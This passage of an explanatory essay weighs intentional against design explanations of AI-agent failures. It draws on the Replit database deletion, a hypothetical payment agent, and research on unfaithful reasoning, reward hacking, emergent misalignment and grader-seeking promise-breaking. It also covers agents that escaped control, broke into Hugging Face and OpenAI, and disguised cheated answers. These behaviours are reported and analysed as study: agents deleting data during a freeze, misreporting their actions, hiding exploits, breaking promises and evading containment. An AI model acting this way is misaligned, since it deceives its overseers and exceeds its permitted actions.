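| The agent deleted live data | It panicked | Testing and the live app shared one database, and the agent could run destructive commands on it | Separate databases, with the agent restricted to the development one by default |
| It made changes during the freeze | It ignored orders | The freeze existed only as a request, and the platform had no way to enforce it | A mode for planning without changing anything |
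| It said recovery was impossible | It lied | It had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback | Access to the documentation, and one-click restore |

The intentional explanations suggest giving firmer orders, but Lemkin had already tried eleven warnings in capitals. The design explanations lead directly to the changes Replit made. According to Digital Watch, developers now have to move changes into the live database themselves. Replit's *Data recovery* documentation page now describes a separate way to restore each database.

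Separating the databases is a good repair because it doesn't depend on knowing why the agent deleted the data. Whether the agent misread the empty results, mistook the live database for a test copy or did something like panic, it would no longer have default access to the live records. But separation doesn't change how the agent tends to behave. If empty results prompt it to run destructive commands, it could still wreck the development database or misuse another tool. To understand that tendency, someone would have to give the agent empty results in a safe copy and see what it does.

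The new planning mode is a weaker repair. SaaStr doubts that it enforces a freeze, because a user who leaves that mode again relies on the agent to follow instructions.

SaaStr's account says that the agent "panicked" and "lied", and still gives a detailed list of design faults, so talk of intentions didn't stop SaaStr from looking further in this case. SaaStr also accepts some responsibility, because its team had never imagined that the preview and development databases could be the same. But this was a very public failure, and Replit's chief executive got involved within days. A supervisor with one misdirected payment has less reason to keep investigating after Nora confesses to carelessness.

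### Whether an agent's account of itself is evidence

After an accident, investigators interview the people involved, who can often say what they saw and what they were trying to do. Operators naturally question agents in the same way. An agent's answer may combine claims about its actions, capabilities and motives. Operators can check claims about actions against the log, and claims about capabilities by reading the documentation or running a quick test. Claims about motives are much harder to check.

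Agents get even checkable claims wrong. In Mittal and colleagues' collection, about 10% of the failures involved an agent misreporting its own actions, such as saying that it had updated a file when it hadn't. Another 3% involved an agent making a false statement about its tools. One user's agent said it couldn't email anyone, although it was connected to Gmail. These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents misreport in general. The 73 users rated misstatements about tools as one of the least serious failures (1.8 out of 5), but Lemkin's agent made a similar misstatement when it gave him false information about rollback.

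The best-known evidence on motives comes from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested two models that write out their reasoning before answering, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When adding the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, the hint had evidently made a difference, so the team checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude's did 25% of the time and R1's 39%.

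An omission is therefore weak evidence that something didn't matter. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 50% chance that the order of the search results influenced Nora, and that Nora would mention such an influence a quarter of the time and never mention it falsely. If Nora's explanation leaves it out, the chance falls only to

0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%.

Yanda Chen's team also trained models in settings where exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned a high score. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of these settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so a long explanation was not a sign of full disclosure.

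These experiments tested what models wrote before answering. An explanation that an operator asks for afterwards may be even less reliable, because the model can write a plausible story that fits both its record of the conversation and the operator's question. Lemkin's question could have prompted a confession in this way. A neutral request, such as "List the commands you ran, in order", suggests less of a story, and the operator can check the answer against the log.

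Models seem to have some access to their own workings. In *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's processing and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the strongest models at this task, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and it very rarely reported one when Lindsey had inserted nothing.

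In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey had also inserted the matching concept earlier in the model's processing, it more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes gave a made-up reason. So a model's claim that it meant to do something can reflect its internal state and still come with a false explanation.

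Developers have since replaced all of these models, and newer ones may be better or worse at reporting on themselves. But the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected run to June 2026, so at least the misreporting of actions and tools has persisted. An operator can reasonably treat an agent's explanation as a suggestion about where to look. For example, "I panicked at the empty results" was useful as a pointer to the empty results.

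### Expecting an agent to find hard what people find hard

Thinking of an agent as a person can also lead the operator to look for faults in the wrong places. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied what they call human projection, which is the assumption that tasks people find hard are also hard for AI. They describe it with a simple formula:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

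A person with a λ of 0 judges correctly how hard tasks are for the AI, while a person with a λ of 1 assumes tasks are as hard for the AI as they are for people. The model also assumes that people think in terms of a single overall ability, so failing an easy task is a worse sign than failing a hard one, just as an employer worries more about a bookkeeper who can't add than about one who struggles with an obscure tax rule.

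To test this, researchers gave 414 multiple-choice questions from school mathematics tests to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, and its accuracy was practically unrelated to how hard people found the questions. It failed roughly a fifth of them at every difficulty level.

The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers thought it had about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and a 65% chance on the hardest. Their predictions fell by about 3 points for each 10-percentage-point increase in a question's difficulty for humans, compared with nearly 7 points among the 222 people who predicted another person's answers. So participants did not treat ChatGPT exactly like a person, but they trusted it too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones.

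Participants also drew stronger conclusions from mistakes on easy questions. After seeing ChatGPT fail one question, they revised their prediction for a different, hard question. The published estimates imply that failing an easy question lowered the prediction by about 5 points more than failing a hard one did. But for this version of ChatGPT, failing an easy question was no stronger a sign that it would fail the other question.

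A field experiment found the same kind of reaction to Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. Most of Dewey's answers were good, but the experiment showed about 900 current or expectant parents real conversations in which it had misunderstood the question. Some saw mistakes a person might make, like answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install one. Others saw stranger mistakes, like answering the same question by recommending baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answers as equally useless. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the humanlike mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones.

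Projection is mainly a problem for supervisors because it leads them to check in the wrong places. Suppose Nora makes 20 errors in 1,000 payments, spread evenly, and the supervisor checks the 100 that would be hardest for a person, such as those in foreign currencies. Those 100 should contain about two errors, the same as 100 payments picked at random. If the errors cluster in payments that look trivial, the supervisor may find none. For example, any clerk who knew about both Harlows could tell them apart at a glance, so the supervisor sees little reason to check that Nora did.

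Seeing many results doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people assigned 60 math problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and saw whether each answer was right. The AI got 66% right on both grade-school and high-school problems. Humans got 78% of the grade-school problems right and 23% of the high-school ones, so it was best to give the grade-school problems to humans and the high-school problems to the AI.

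The team presented the AI to some participants as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and descriptions in the active voice, and to others as a "black box" described in the passive voice. At the end, 34% of the Morgan group chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. Fewer people in the Morgan group chose the best combination (55%, against 73% in the black-box group).

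This is one of the few experiments in which a humanlike presentation led people to assign work less well. According to the theory, this might happen because someone who believes in a single overall ability, and sees Morgan beat humans at high-school problems, will infer that it also beats them at grade-school ones.

But using the AI for everything would lower the score only slightly, from about 14.4 right with the best combination to about 13.2, on 10 problems of each kind. The groups were also small, and the presentations differed in several ways at once, so the name may not have mattered. In an earlier sample of 309, people also used the AI for everything less often when it was presented as a black box, but they did not choose the best combination more often. Dreyfuss and Raux attributed this to confusion about which problems were hard for people, and labelled the problems more clearly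 for the later sample.

The ChatGPT results come from an old model, and current models are far better at mathematics. But the tasks that are hard for models still don't always match the ones that are hard for people. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested newer models on tasks that economists use to make people exert effort. The models averaged 100% on addition and 94% on decoding letters, but had trouble counting zeros, which takes people less effort. They also did poorly on Sudoku, which is hard for people too, so human difficulty is sometimes a useful guide.

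According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This expectation can tempt operators to conclude that Nora is careless after one bad payment, or reliable after a hundred easy successes.

### Whether a better explanation leads to a better repair

No published experiment appears to have compared how well human operators repair the same agent failure when it is explained by the agent's intentions and when it is explained by its design. The closest evidence comes from software, where AI agents did the repairs.

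In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) gave five repair agents 300 real software faults to fix. Each agent worked once from the user's report alone and once with an added diagnosis. A program produced the diagnosis by comparing failed test runs with passing ones and listing, in order, the points where they diverged.

The researchers illustrate this with a small program that should return the middle of three numbers. Standard methods flag the line most associated with failure, but a successful run also uses that line. It is more useful to know that the failing run reaches it when the second number is smaller than the first. Likewise, knowing that the search listed two Harlows and the agent took the first helps more than knowing that the payment tool sent the money to Harlow Print.

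Giving agents the diagnosis raised the share of faults they fixed from 48.5% to 70.9% for those using Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 31.2% to 56.1% for those using Qwen3.5. A diagnosis taken from a different fault made almost no difference, and most of the gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the causes or gave only their locations. The agents benefited from an accurate account of how the specific failure happened, not just from having more text.

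Smytzek and colleagues compared a design explanation with no explanation, so the result can't show that an intentional explanation would have done worse. They also started with tests that reproduced each fault, which an operator investigating a new failure may not have. The diagnosis shows where the runs diverge but doesn't prove that one step caused the next.

Similar work on agents' own failures is less conclusive. *CUADebug* (2026) found that agents that operate a computer recovered from more failures when they tried again with guidance based on the root cause. But the guidance combined several elements, including where to restart, so the diagnosis may not explain all of the improvement. Explanations based on design can also be wrong. *AgentRx* (2026), which looks for the point in an agent's record where recovery became impossible, reports that weak or false warning signs can lead to wrong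 diagnoses.

In the Harlow case the design explanation is also the true one, so operators who received it might do better only because it was true. An experiment would have to separate the type of explanation from its accuracy. Researchers could give all operators the same log and access to the same instructions, search and payment tool, but vary a one-line summary of the failure. One group would read that Nora got careless, another that Nora took the first match, and a third, falsely, that Nora misread the scanned invoice. A fourth would get no summary. Researchers could then run each repaired agent on new invoices from similarly named suppliers, including some above £10,000, and count the wrong and unapproved payments. If the group told about the scanned invoice did as badly as the group told about carelessness, the accuracy of the explanation would matter more than whether it refers to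 a state of mind.

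## When treating an agent as a character predicts what it will do

"Carelessness" was a poor explanation of the payment to Harlow Print, but the supervisor also has to predict what Nora will do in new situations. Suppose the firm wants Nora to answer suppliers' emails as well. Nobody has tested how Nora responds when a supplier begs for early payment, and knowing that Nora consists of a language model, some instructions and a few tools gives the supervisor little idea of what will happen. "Nora is obliging and hates to refuse anyone" at least suggests a guess. How good such guesses are depends on whether a language model has something like a character, meaning traits that go together and carry over from one situation to the next.

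### How a model could acquire a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the fullest argument that treating an agent as a character predicts what it will do. The argument starts from how developers train language models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict how a text continues, which requires some understanding of people. In the paper's example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and the model continues the story by having David give her a lukewarm reference. A model that can do this for novels, speeches and web forums has learned to simulate many characters.

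In post-training, the developer gives the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusts it until the Assistant's replies are suitably helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues argue that this mostly selects and refines one of the characters the model can already play. That character's traits then largely determine how the finished product behaves. They compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They think attributing beliefs and goals to the model may be a mistake, but attributing them to the Assistant is as sensible as saying that David wants the job.

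The theory comes with a rule for predicting the effects of training. Take a reply that training reinforces and ask what sort of character would give it in that situation. The Assistant should become more like that character. In its strictest form, the theory treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is:

new odds = old odds × (chance that character A would write this ÷ chance that character B would)

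Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious rather than helpful start at 1 to 999. A malicious programmer would put a security flaw into half of all simple tasks, and a helpful one would do so by accident in 1% of them. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds by 50, so after two examples the odds are about 2.5 to 1 that the Assistant is malicious. But if the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps for a class on security, both characters would have written it and the odds wouldn't change. Real training doesn't work this neatly, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of this view somewhat too strong.

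### Narrow training and broad misconduct

A 2025 result resembles that calculation. Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. Marks and colleagues recount that the models also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, which has no obvious connection with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on the same code did not produce it when the user's message explicitly asked for insecure code.

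Wang and colleagues later found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger in the misbehaving versions. Artificially strengthening the pattern produced more misconduct, and weakening it produced less. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* also reports patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Training on bad code therefore seems to have pushed the model towards a type of character it had already learned about.

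Someone reasoning only by analogy with people would probably have made a different prediction. A programmer whose employer demands shoddy code for a month may become sloppy or cynical, but won't start wanting to rule the world. In a related experiment, training a model to use archaic bird names led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. A person who learned the old names would still know that there are 50. People bring a settled identity to whatever they learn, but training can apparently still change which character a model plays. Predicting these results requires knowing which traits go together in human writing, and also something about training that has no real counterpart in human life.

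The human analogy better explains why an explicit request makes the training harmless. Marks and colleagues point out that praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, while praising a child for playing a bully in the school play doesn't.

But they published their account after these results were known. It is much easier to imagine a character who would both sabotage code and threaten humanity than it would have been to predict the threats from the sabotage.

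### Where the theory is weaker

Some model behaviour isn't very human. Models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, correctly reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then apologised for the confusion. Marks and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the limitations of the underlying model, which writes the character's words, much as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a scientist who does.

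This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can call any behaviour that doesn't fit a bad performance. At best, operators can use an agent's character to predict what it will attempt, but not whether it will succeed. Nora, for example, could be very conscientious and still be unable to tell the two Harlows apart.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is. All of a system's goals might belong to the character, or the model might have alien goals of its own and use the character only as a mask. They also consider an intermediate possibility, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching characters, for example to keep users engaged, even if none of the characters cares about engagement.

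One of their experiments shows that the character's preferences can affect even text written in a user's voice. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a harmless task and a very harmful one. Claude had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the Assistant. In its continuations, the coin landed on the harmless task 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the model from before post-training typically split close to evenly between the two tasks.

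The theory may also become less accurate as developers do more post-training, since a model could learn goals that don't come from any character. Marks and colleagues say they didn't notice this in 2025, when post-training grew considerably, but they didn't measure it.

### A model that follows the grader

In much of post-training, an automated grader scores the model's work, and the developer adjusts the model to earn higher scores. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this teaches a model to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. This is normally hard to tell, because the grader usually rewards what users and developers want anyway.

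The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs about a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developer wants. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two. Both copies then took a test in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can complete its programming task only by breaking that promise.

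The team did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, so it was not simply more dishonest. The grader's influence grew during training, from a gap of 16 percentage points to one of 78. The 87% is also close to how often the late version broke its promise before it had seen any documents. A test involving falsified reports gave a similar pattern.

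The team also tried trivial coding-style questions, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, some fictitious EU laws. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Training that rewards outright cheating had a similar effect on another model, gpt-oss-120b. In one comparison, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

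These results come mostly from short programming tasks, and the trend over time comes from a single training run. The increase was unclear in some tests. The model tested also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

Someone reasoning by analogy with people could have predicted either outcome. Salespeople on commission learn to chase the commission, and the late version looks much like them. But an honest person keeps a promise whatever the bonus scheme, and developers want the Assistant to be honest. To choose between these comparisons, one has to know how the developer trained the model.

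Yet the best short description of the late version is an intentional one, that it does what it believes the grader rewards. When the team changed that belief, the behaviour changed too. The description "it has had a lot of reinforcement learning" doesn't distinguish the copy that broke its promise 87% of the time from the copy that did so 9% of the time. If Nora's model were like this, telling it to be honest might work only while honesty seemed to earn the score. A dashboard that counts cleared invoices could then influence its behaviour more than the instructions.

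### The lesson from the chimpanzees

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they were teaching apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes how Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and discovered that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated demands for an orange.

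Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that research on AI "scheming" (secretly pursuing goals that conflict with what people want) has made similar mistakes. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, rarely defines what would count as evidence, and describes results in mental terms that they don't justify. In a study of cheating at chess, for example, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though a bad move would look the same. Another paper reported that models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and concluded that models know when someone is testing them. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to claiming that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones.

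They want people to justify mental language, not stop using it. To deceive someone, for instance, an agent must say something false while having an accurate representation of the truth. No one has shown that Replit's coding agent met this standard when it told Jason Lemkin that his data was permanently lost, so "lied" may be the wrong word.

They also object that a language model has no single identity. A good actor can play a gangster convincingly, but that reveals little about what the actor wants or will do offstage. Marks and colleagues make almost the same comparison but reach the opposite conclusion, because they think post-training makes one role the default. The disagreement is largely about how stable that role is. Research that Marks and colleagues cite suggests it is only fairly stable, since emotional conversations can make a model drift away from the Assistant role. Operators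 can probably trust an agent's apparent character more in situations like those where they observed it.

Højmark and colleagues' experiment a year later answers some of these criticisms. They compared opposite conditions, included a control authority, and first checked their method on models they had trained to favour a known party. The method identified that party in most of these checks, but not all. Summerfield and colleagues themselves single out the paper on emergent misalignment for testing carefully when the effect occurs. The better evidence for character-level explanation therefore rests on more than a few striking transcripts.

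Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are common and becoming more so. They argue that the assumptions behind these terms, though often useful, keep researchers from considering alternatives. Two such assumptions are that a model has to reason in natural language and that researchers should evaluate it with tests designed for people. Operators could easily make the second assumption too. A bookkeeping exam is a sensible way to test a new clerk, but Nora might pass one and still pay the wrong supplier whenever two names look alike. A thousand slightly altered invoices would be a better test, but an operator who thinks of Nora as a clerk is unlikely to think of it.

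### The dispute over the Hugging Face incident

In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training began to coordinate with one another without permission. Over the following months, some agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and later agents broke into OpenAI's own systems.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold these events for a general audience in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026). He describes three successive "civilizations", likens two of the leading agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great, and says that agents became "giddy with excitement" when they found one another. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called this account "dangerously misleading" in a post on X. Marcus (2026) agrees with Seth and reprints the core of the post in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth writes that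 agents don't experience time, want things or die, and that they follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". He fears that talk of excitement and sacrifice distracts people from OpenAI's lax containment and testing, leads them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

Patel replied in an addendum to the essay that the behaviour was "impossible to make sense of" without concepts such as intention and motivation, according to Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. Others in the industry were also divided, even within the same company. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Google DeepMind wanted researchers to drop words such as "self-sacrificing". Henry Shevlin, also at Google DeepMind, warned that thinking of these systems as mere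 tools makes them seem more passive than they are. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and one of its researchers disagreed with each other along similar lines. At Anthropic, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, counted the agents' "selflessness" among the scariest parts of the incident.

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) argues that human terms help predict how agents will behave. Some of the agents Goedecke discusses let others persuade them to sacrifice themselves. Some worked on tasks that helped only the group, some planned while others carried out the plans, and a few argued or refused to cooperate. According to Goedecke, thinking of agents as broadly human-like explains all of this at once, whereas thinking of them as "stochastic parrots", which merely recombine the text they learned from, requires a new theory for each kind of behaviour.

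This argument would be more convincing if someone had written the predictions down beforehand. People sometimes cooperate and sometimes refuse, so a human-like agent could have done either, and Goedecke's list includes both. Goedecke cites a 2009 essay as arguably an early prediction of coordinated, self-sacrificing AI, but one successful prediction is weak evidence unless we also know how many others failed.

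The stochastic parrot view is also a weak alternative to compare with the character view. According to Patel, OpenAI had been training the model to collaborate with other agents and to persist with tasks that seem impossible, and had accidentally given it some that really were impossible. Someone who knew this and thought of agents purely as products of their training could have predicted both the cooperation and the persistence.

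Patel's account contains one episode that is hard to explain without beliefs. The test checked only whether an answer was right, so it would have accepted the answers many of the agents already had. Those agents still kept working on ways to make their answers look legitimate. Their messages suggest that they expected the test to check for cheating. An agent's account of its own reasons can be wrong, but this belief also fits what the agents did. Seth's comparison with water can't explain the extra work, because it doesn't specify which direction is downhill for an agent.

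Seth's worry about distraction concerns readers, who may remember Alexander the Great from Patel's essay better than they remember OpenAI's test. The essay doesn't hide OpenAI's mistakes. It calls AI training "kinda sloppy" and suggests that OpenAI got lazy about the test. When Heraghty and colleagues gave construction staff a report centred on workers' errors, the staff proposed more remedies aimed at people. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with accounts of the Hugging Face incident.

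### Prediction, feeling and blame

The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments because they combine three separate claims: that words such as "want" and "believe" help predict what agents do, that agents have feelings, and that agents can bear blame. Seth, for example, argues that agents don't want or assume anything because they experience nothing. But the promise-breaking model acted on what it believed about the grader, in the sense that matters for prediction, whether or not it experienced anything.

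Terms like "want" can be useful even where there are no feelings, as with Dennett's chess program. Goedecke gives the example of Hamlet, who fears acting rashly although he is only words on a page. Seth (2026) argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If that is right, today's agents feel nothing, but predictions based on their goals will work just as well.

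Successfully predicting an agent's behavior by treating it as a character can't show that it has feelings. If a model has learned how people write when they are upset, it will produce similar text in situations that would upset people, whether or not it feels anything. Marks and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. An operator who sees such messages should probably pause the agent and check its recent work, regardless of whether it actually feels panic. Goedecke adds that nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious, which may be right but needs a separate argument.

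Marks and colleagues recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, partly because of how a model might otherwise behave. It may portray a character that believes people have mistreated it, and such a character might sabotage its developer. They think it plausible but highly uncertain that AI systems have conscious experiences. Their warning about sabotage doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious, because it is a prediction about behaviour, and it could be wrong even if AI systems do suffer.

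Blame requires more than predictability. Parents can accurately predict what a two-year-old will do near an open biscuit tin, but they don't hold the child responsible the way they would an adult. Having feelings isn't enough either, since a baby has feelings but can't yet understand norms, which the path model requires for blame.

Blaming an agent would not excuse the company behind it either. Goedecke compares the agents to overenthusiastic interns. If OpenAI's interns had broken into Hugging Face, people would still hold OpenAI responsible without needing proof that the interns had no minds. Critics reply that describing agents in human terms shifts blame in practice. Hurley quotes one critic, Matthew Kenney, as saying that it moves the blame from the company to "some abstract entity". There is little evidence for this so far. In Joo's experiment with separate blame ratings for the AI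 and the company, giving the AI a persona increased the blame it received without reducing the company's.

### How to test an explanation

A supervisor can test whether a character-level explanation is useful by using it to predict something new. Suppose one colleague thinks Nora skips approvals because she is eager to clear the queue, and another thinks she occasionally overlooks the written rule, regardless of the queue. Before any test, both write down how often they expect Nora to skip the approval on payments above £10,000. The first predicts 30% when the instructions mention a deadline and 5% when they don't, while the second predicts 10% either way.

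They then run 50 payments of each kind in a test copy of the system. Nora skips the approval 12 times with the deadline and twice without it. These results are about 130 times as likely under the first colleague's forecast as under the second's. The firm now has a good reason to describe Nora as eager that doesn't depend on how Nora writes or what it says about itself. If Nora had skipped the approval five times in each case, the results would not have supported that description.

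Different explanations can also imply different repairs. Removing the deadline from the instructions should help if eagerness is the problem, but not if Nora just overlooks the rule. But as with Replit's separate databases, a payment tool that refuses unapproved payments above £10,000 would work whichever colleague is right.

The same kind of test could settle part of the argument about OpenAI's agents. Patel writes that some of them had become "super desperate" because their tasks were impossible. Researchers could give agents impossible tasks in a secure setting and let some of them report that a task can't be done. If "desperate" is a good description, having that option should reduce rule-breaking even when reporting earns no score. If the agents care only about the score, the option should reduce rule-breaking only when the grader rewards an honest report of failure. OpenAI would then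 know whether to change its scoring or give its agents a way to stop.

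## Who answers for an agent's actions and which safeguards help

Testing Nora may show why it skips approvals, but someone still has to answer for the £14,200 loss, and the firm could blame the wrong party. If it blames Nora, the loss looks like an unreliable colleague's mistake, and nobody asks who let the agent send money without a working limit. If it blames the supervisor, it punishes the last person near the payment, who may have had no way to stop it. A firm could even present Nora as a star employee in good months, then ask why the supervisor wasn't watching in bad ones.

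### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that human operators can take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it, and that this protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room didn't show the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

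Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. A later Associated Press story opened with operators who couldn't tell what was happening in the reactor, and mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had cut corners on testing valves.

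Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects that "human error" nearly always means an operator's error and hardly ever a designer's or a manager's.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians' only sign that something was wrong was that patients said they felt pain. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when people look for a culprit right after an accident, and when the operators could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

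Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. The experiments on blame and AI have mixed results, and in Joo's, a persona increased blame on the AI without clearly reducing blame on the company. But the cases do show that a firm can misplace blame even when the machine has no persona, as with the reactor, which nobody had named.

### A choice that changes nothing

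Operators may also blame themselves for things they couldn't prevent. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. Whenever the drone got into trouble, the screen showed six possible actions, and people had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI assistant greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. The assistant never removed the right action, but on the last flight the drone crashed whatever people did.

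Afterwards, people who'd had only one action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had understood less. People with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from one another.

Faas and colleagues take this to mean that designers could remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But no choice was meaningful on the last flight, and people with two useless buttons still felt about as responsible as people with six. Both groups felt more responsible than people with one. Useless options could therefore lead someone to enter a moral crumple zone willingly. However, the ratings may also reflect the earlier flights, when people with several options had caused some avoidable crashes by choosing badly, while people with one option rarely had the chance.

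The paper contradicts itself about whether people with fewer options blamed the AI differently. Its abstract reports that judgements of the AI's responsibility did not differ between the groups, but its results section reports a significant difference (H = 11.35, p < 0.01), mainly between people with one action and people with six. The paper reports that ratings "varied more" with one action, but not whether they rose or fell. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly. The experiment is therefore poor evidence on whether powerless overseers shift blame onto the AI.

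People with only one available action also crashed the drone least, because the assistant was always right. People with two or four actions did no better than people with six, so the only restriction that improved safety also left the human with nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues ask whether requiring human oversight has any point in such a case. The restriction would be worse if the assistant were sometimes wrong, since the overseer could then only approve its mistake or do nothing.

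Listing the supervisor as Nora's owner achieves little unless the supervisor has the power to pause payments, change the tool or refuse a deadline. It may even do harm by giving everyone else someone to blame.

### What the law settles

Firms that blame their AI have so far had little success in law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

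Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

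This was a small claim, and Air Canada gave no reasons for its argument, so the decision doesn't show how a court would treat a better one. But if a company is equally responsible for wrong information from a chatbot and from a static page, giving the chatbot a persona, such as the name Nora, shouldn't change that.

California has put a similar principle into law. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the bill arose from a concern about foreseeability. Courts often ask whether a defendant could have foreseen a harm, and autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither their developers nor their deployers foresaw.

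The law stops a firm from blaming its agent, but it doesn't make the firm liable for everything the agent does. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of "any other person or entity". For example, a deployer could argue that the developer or a particular worker was at fault.

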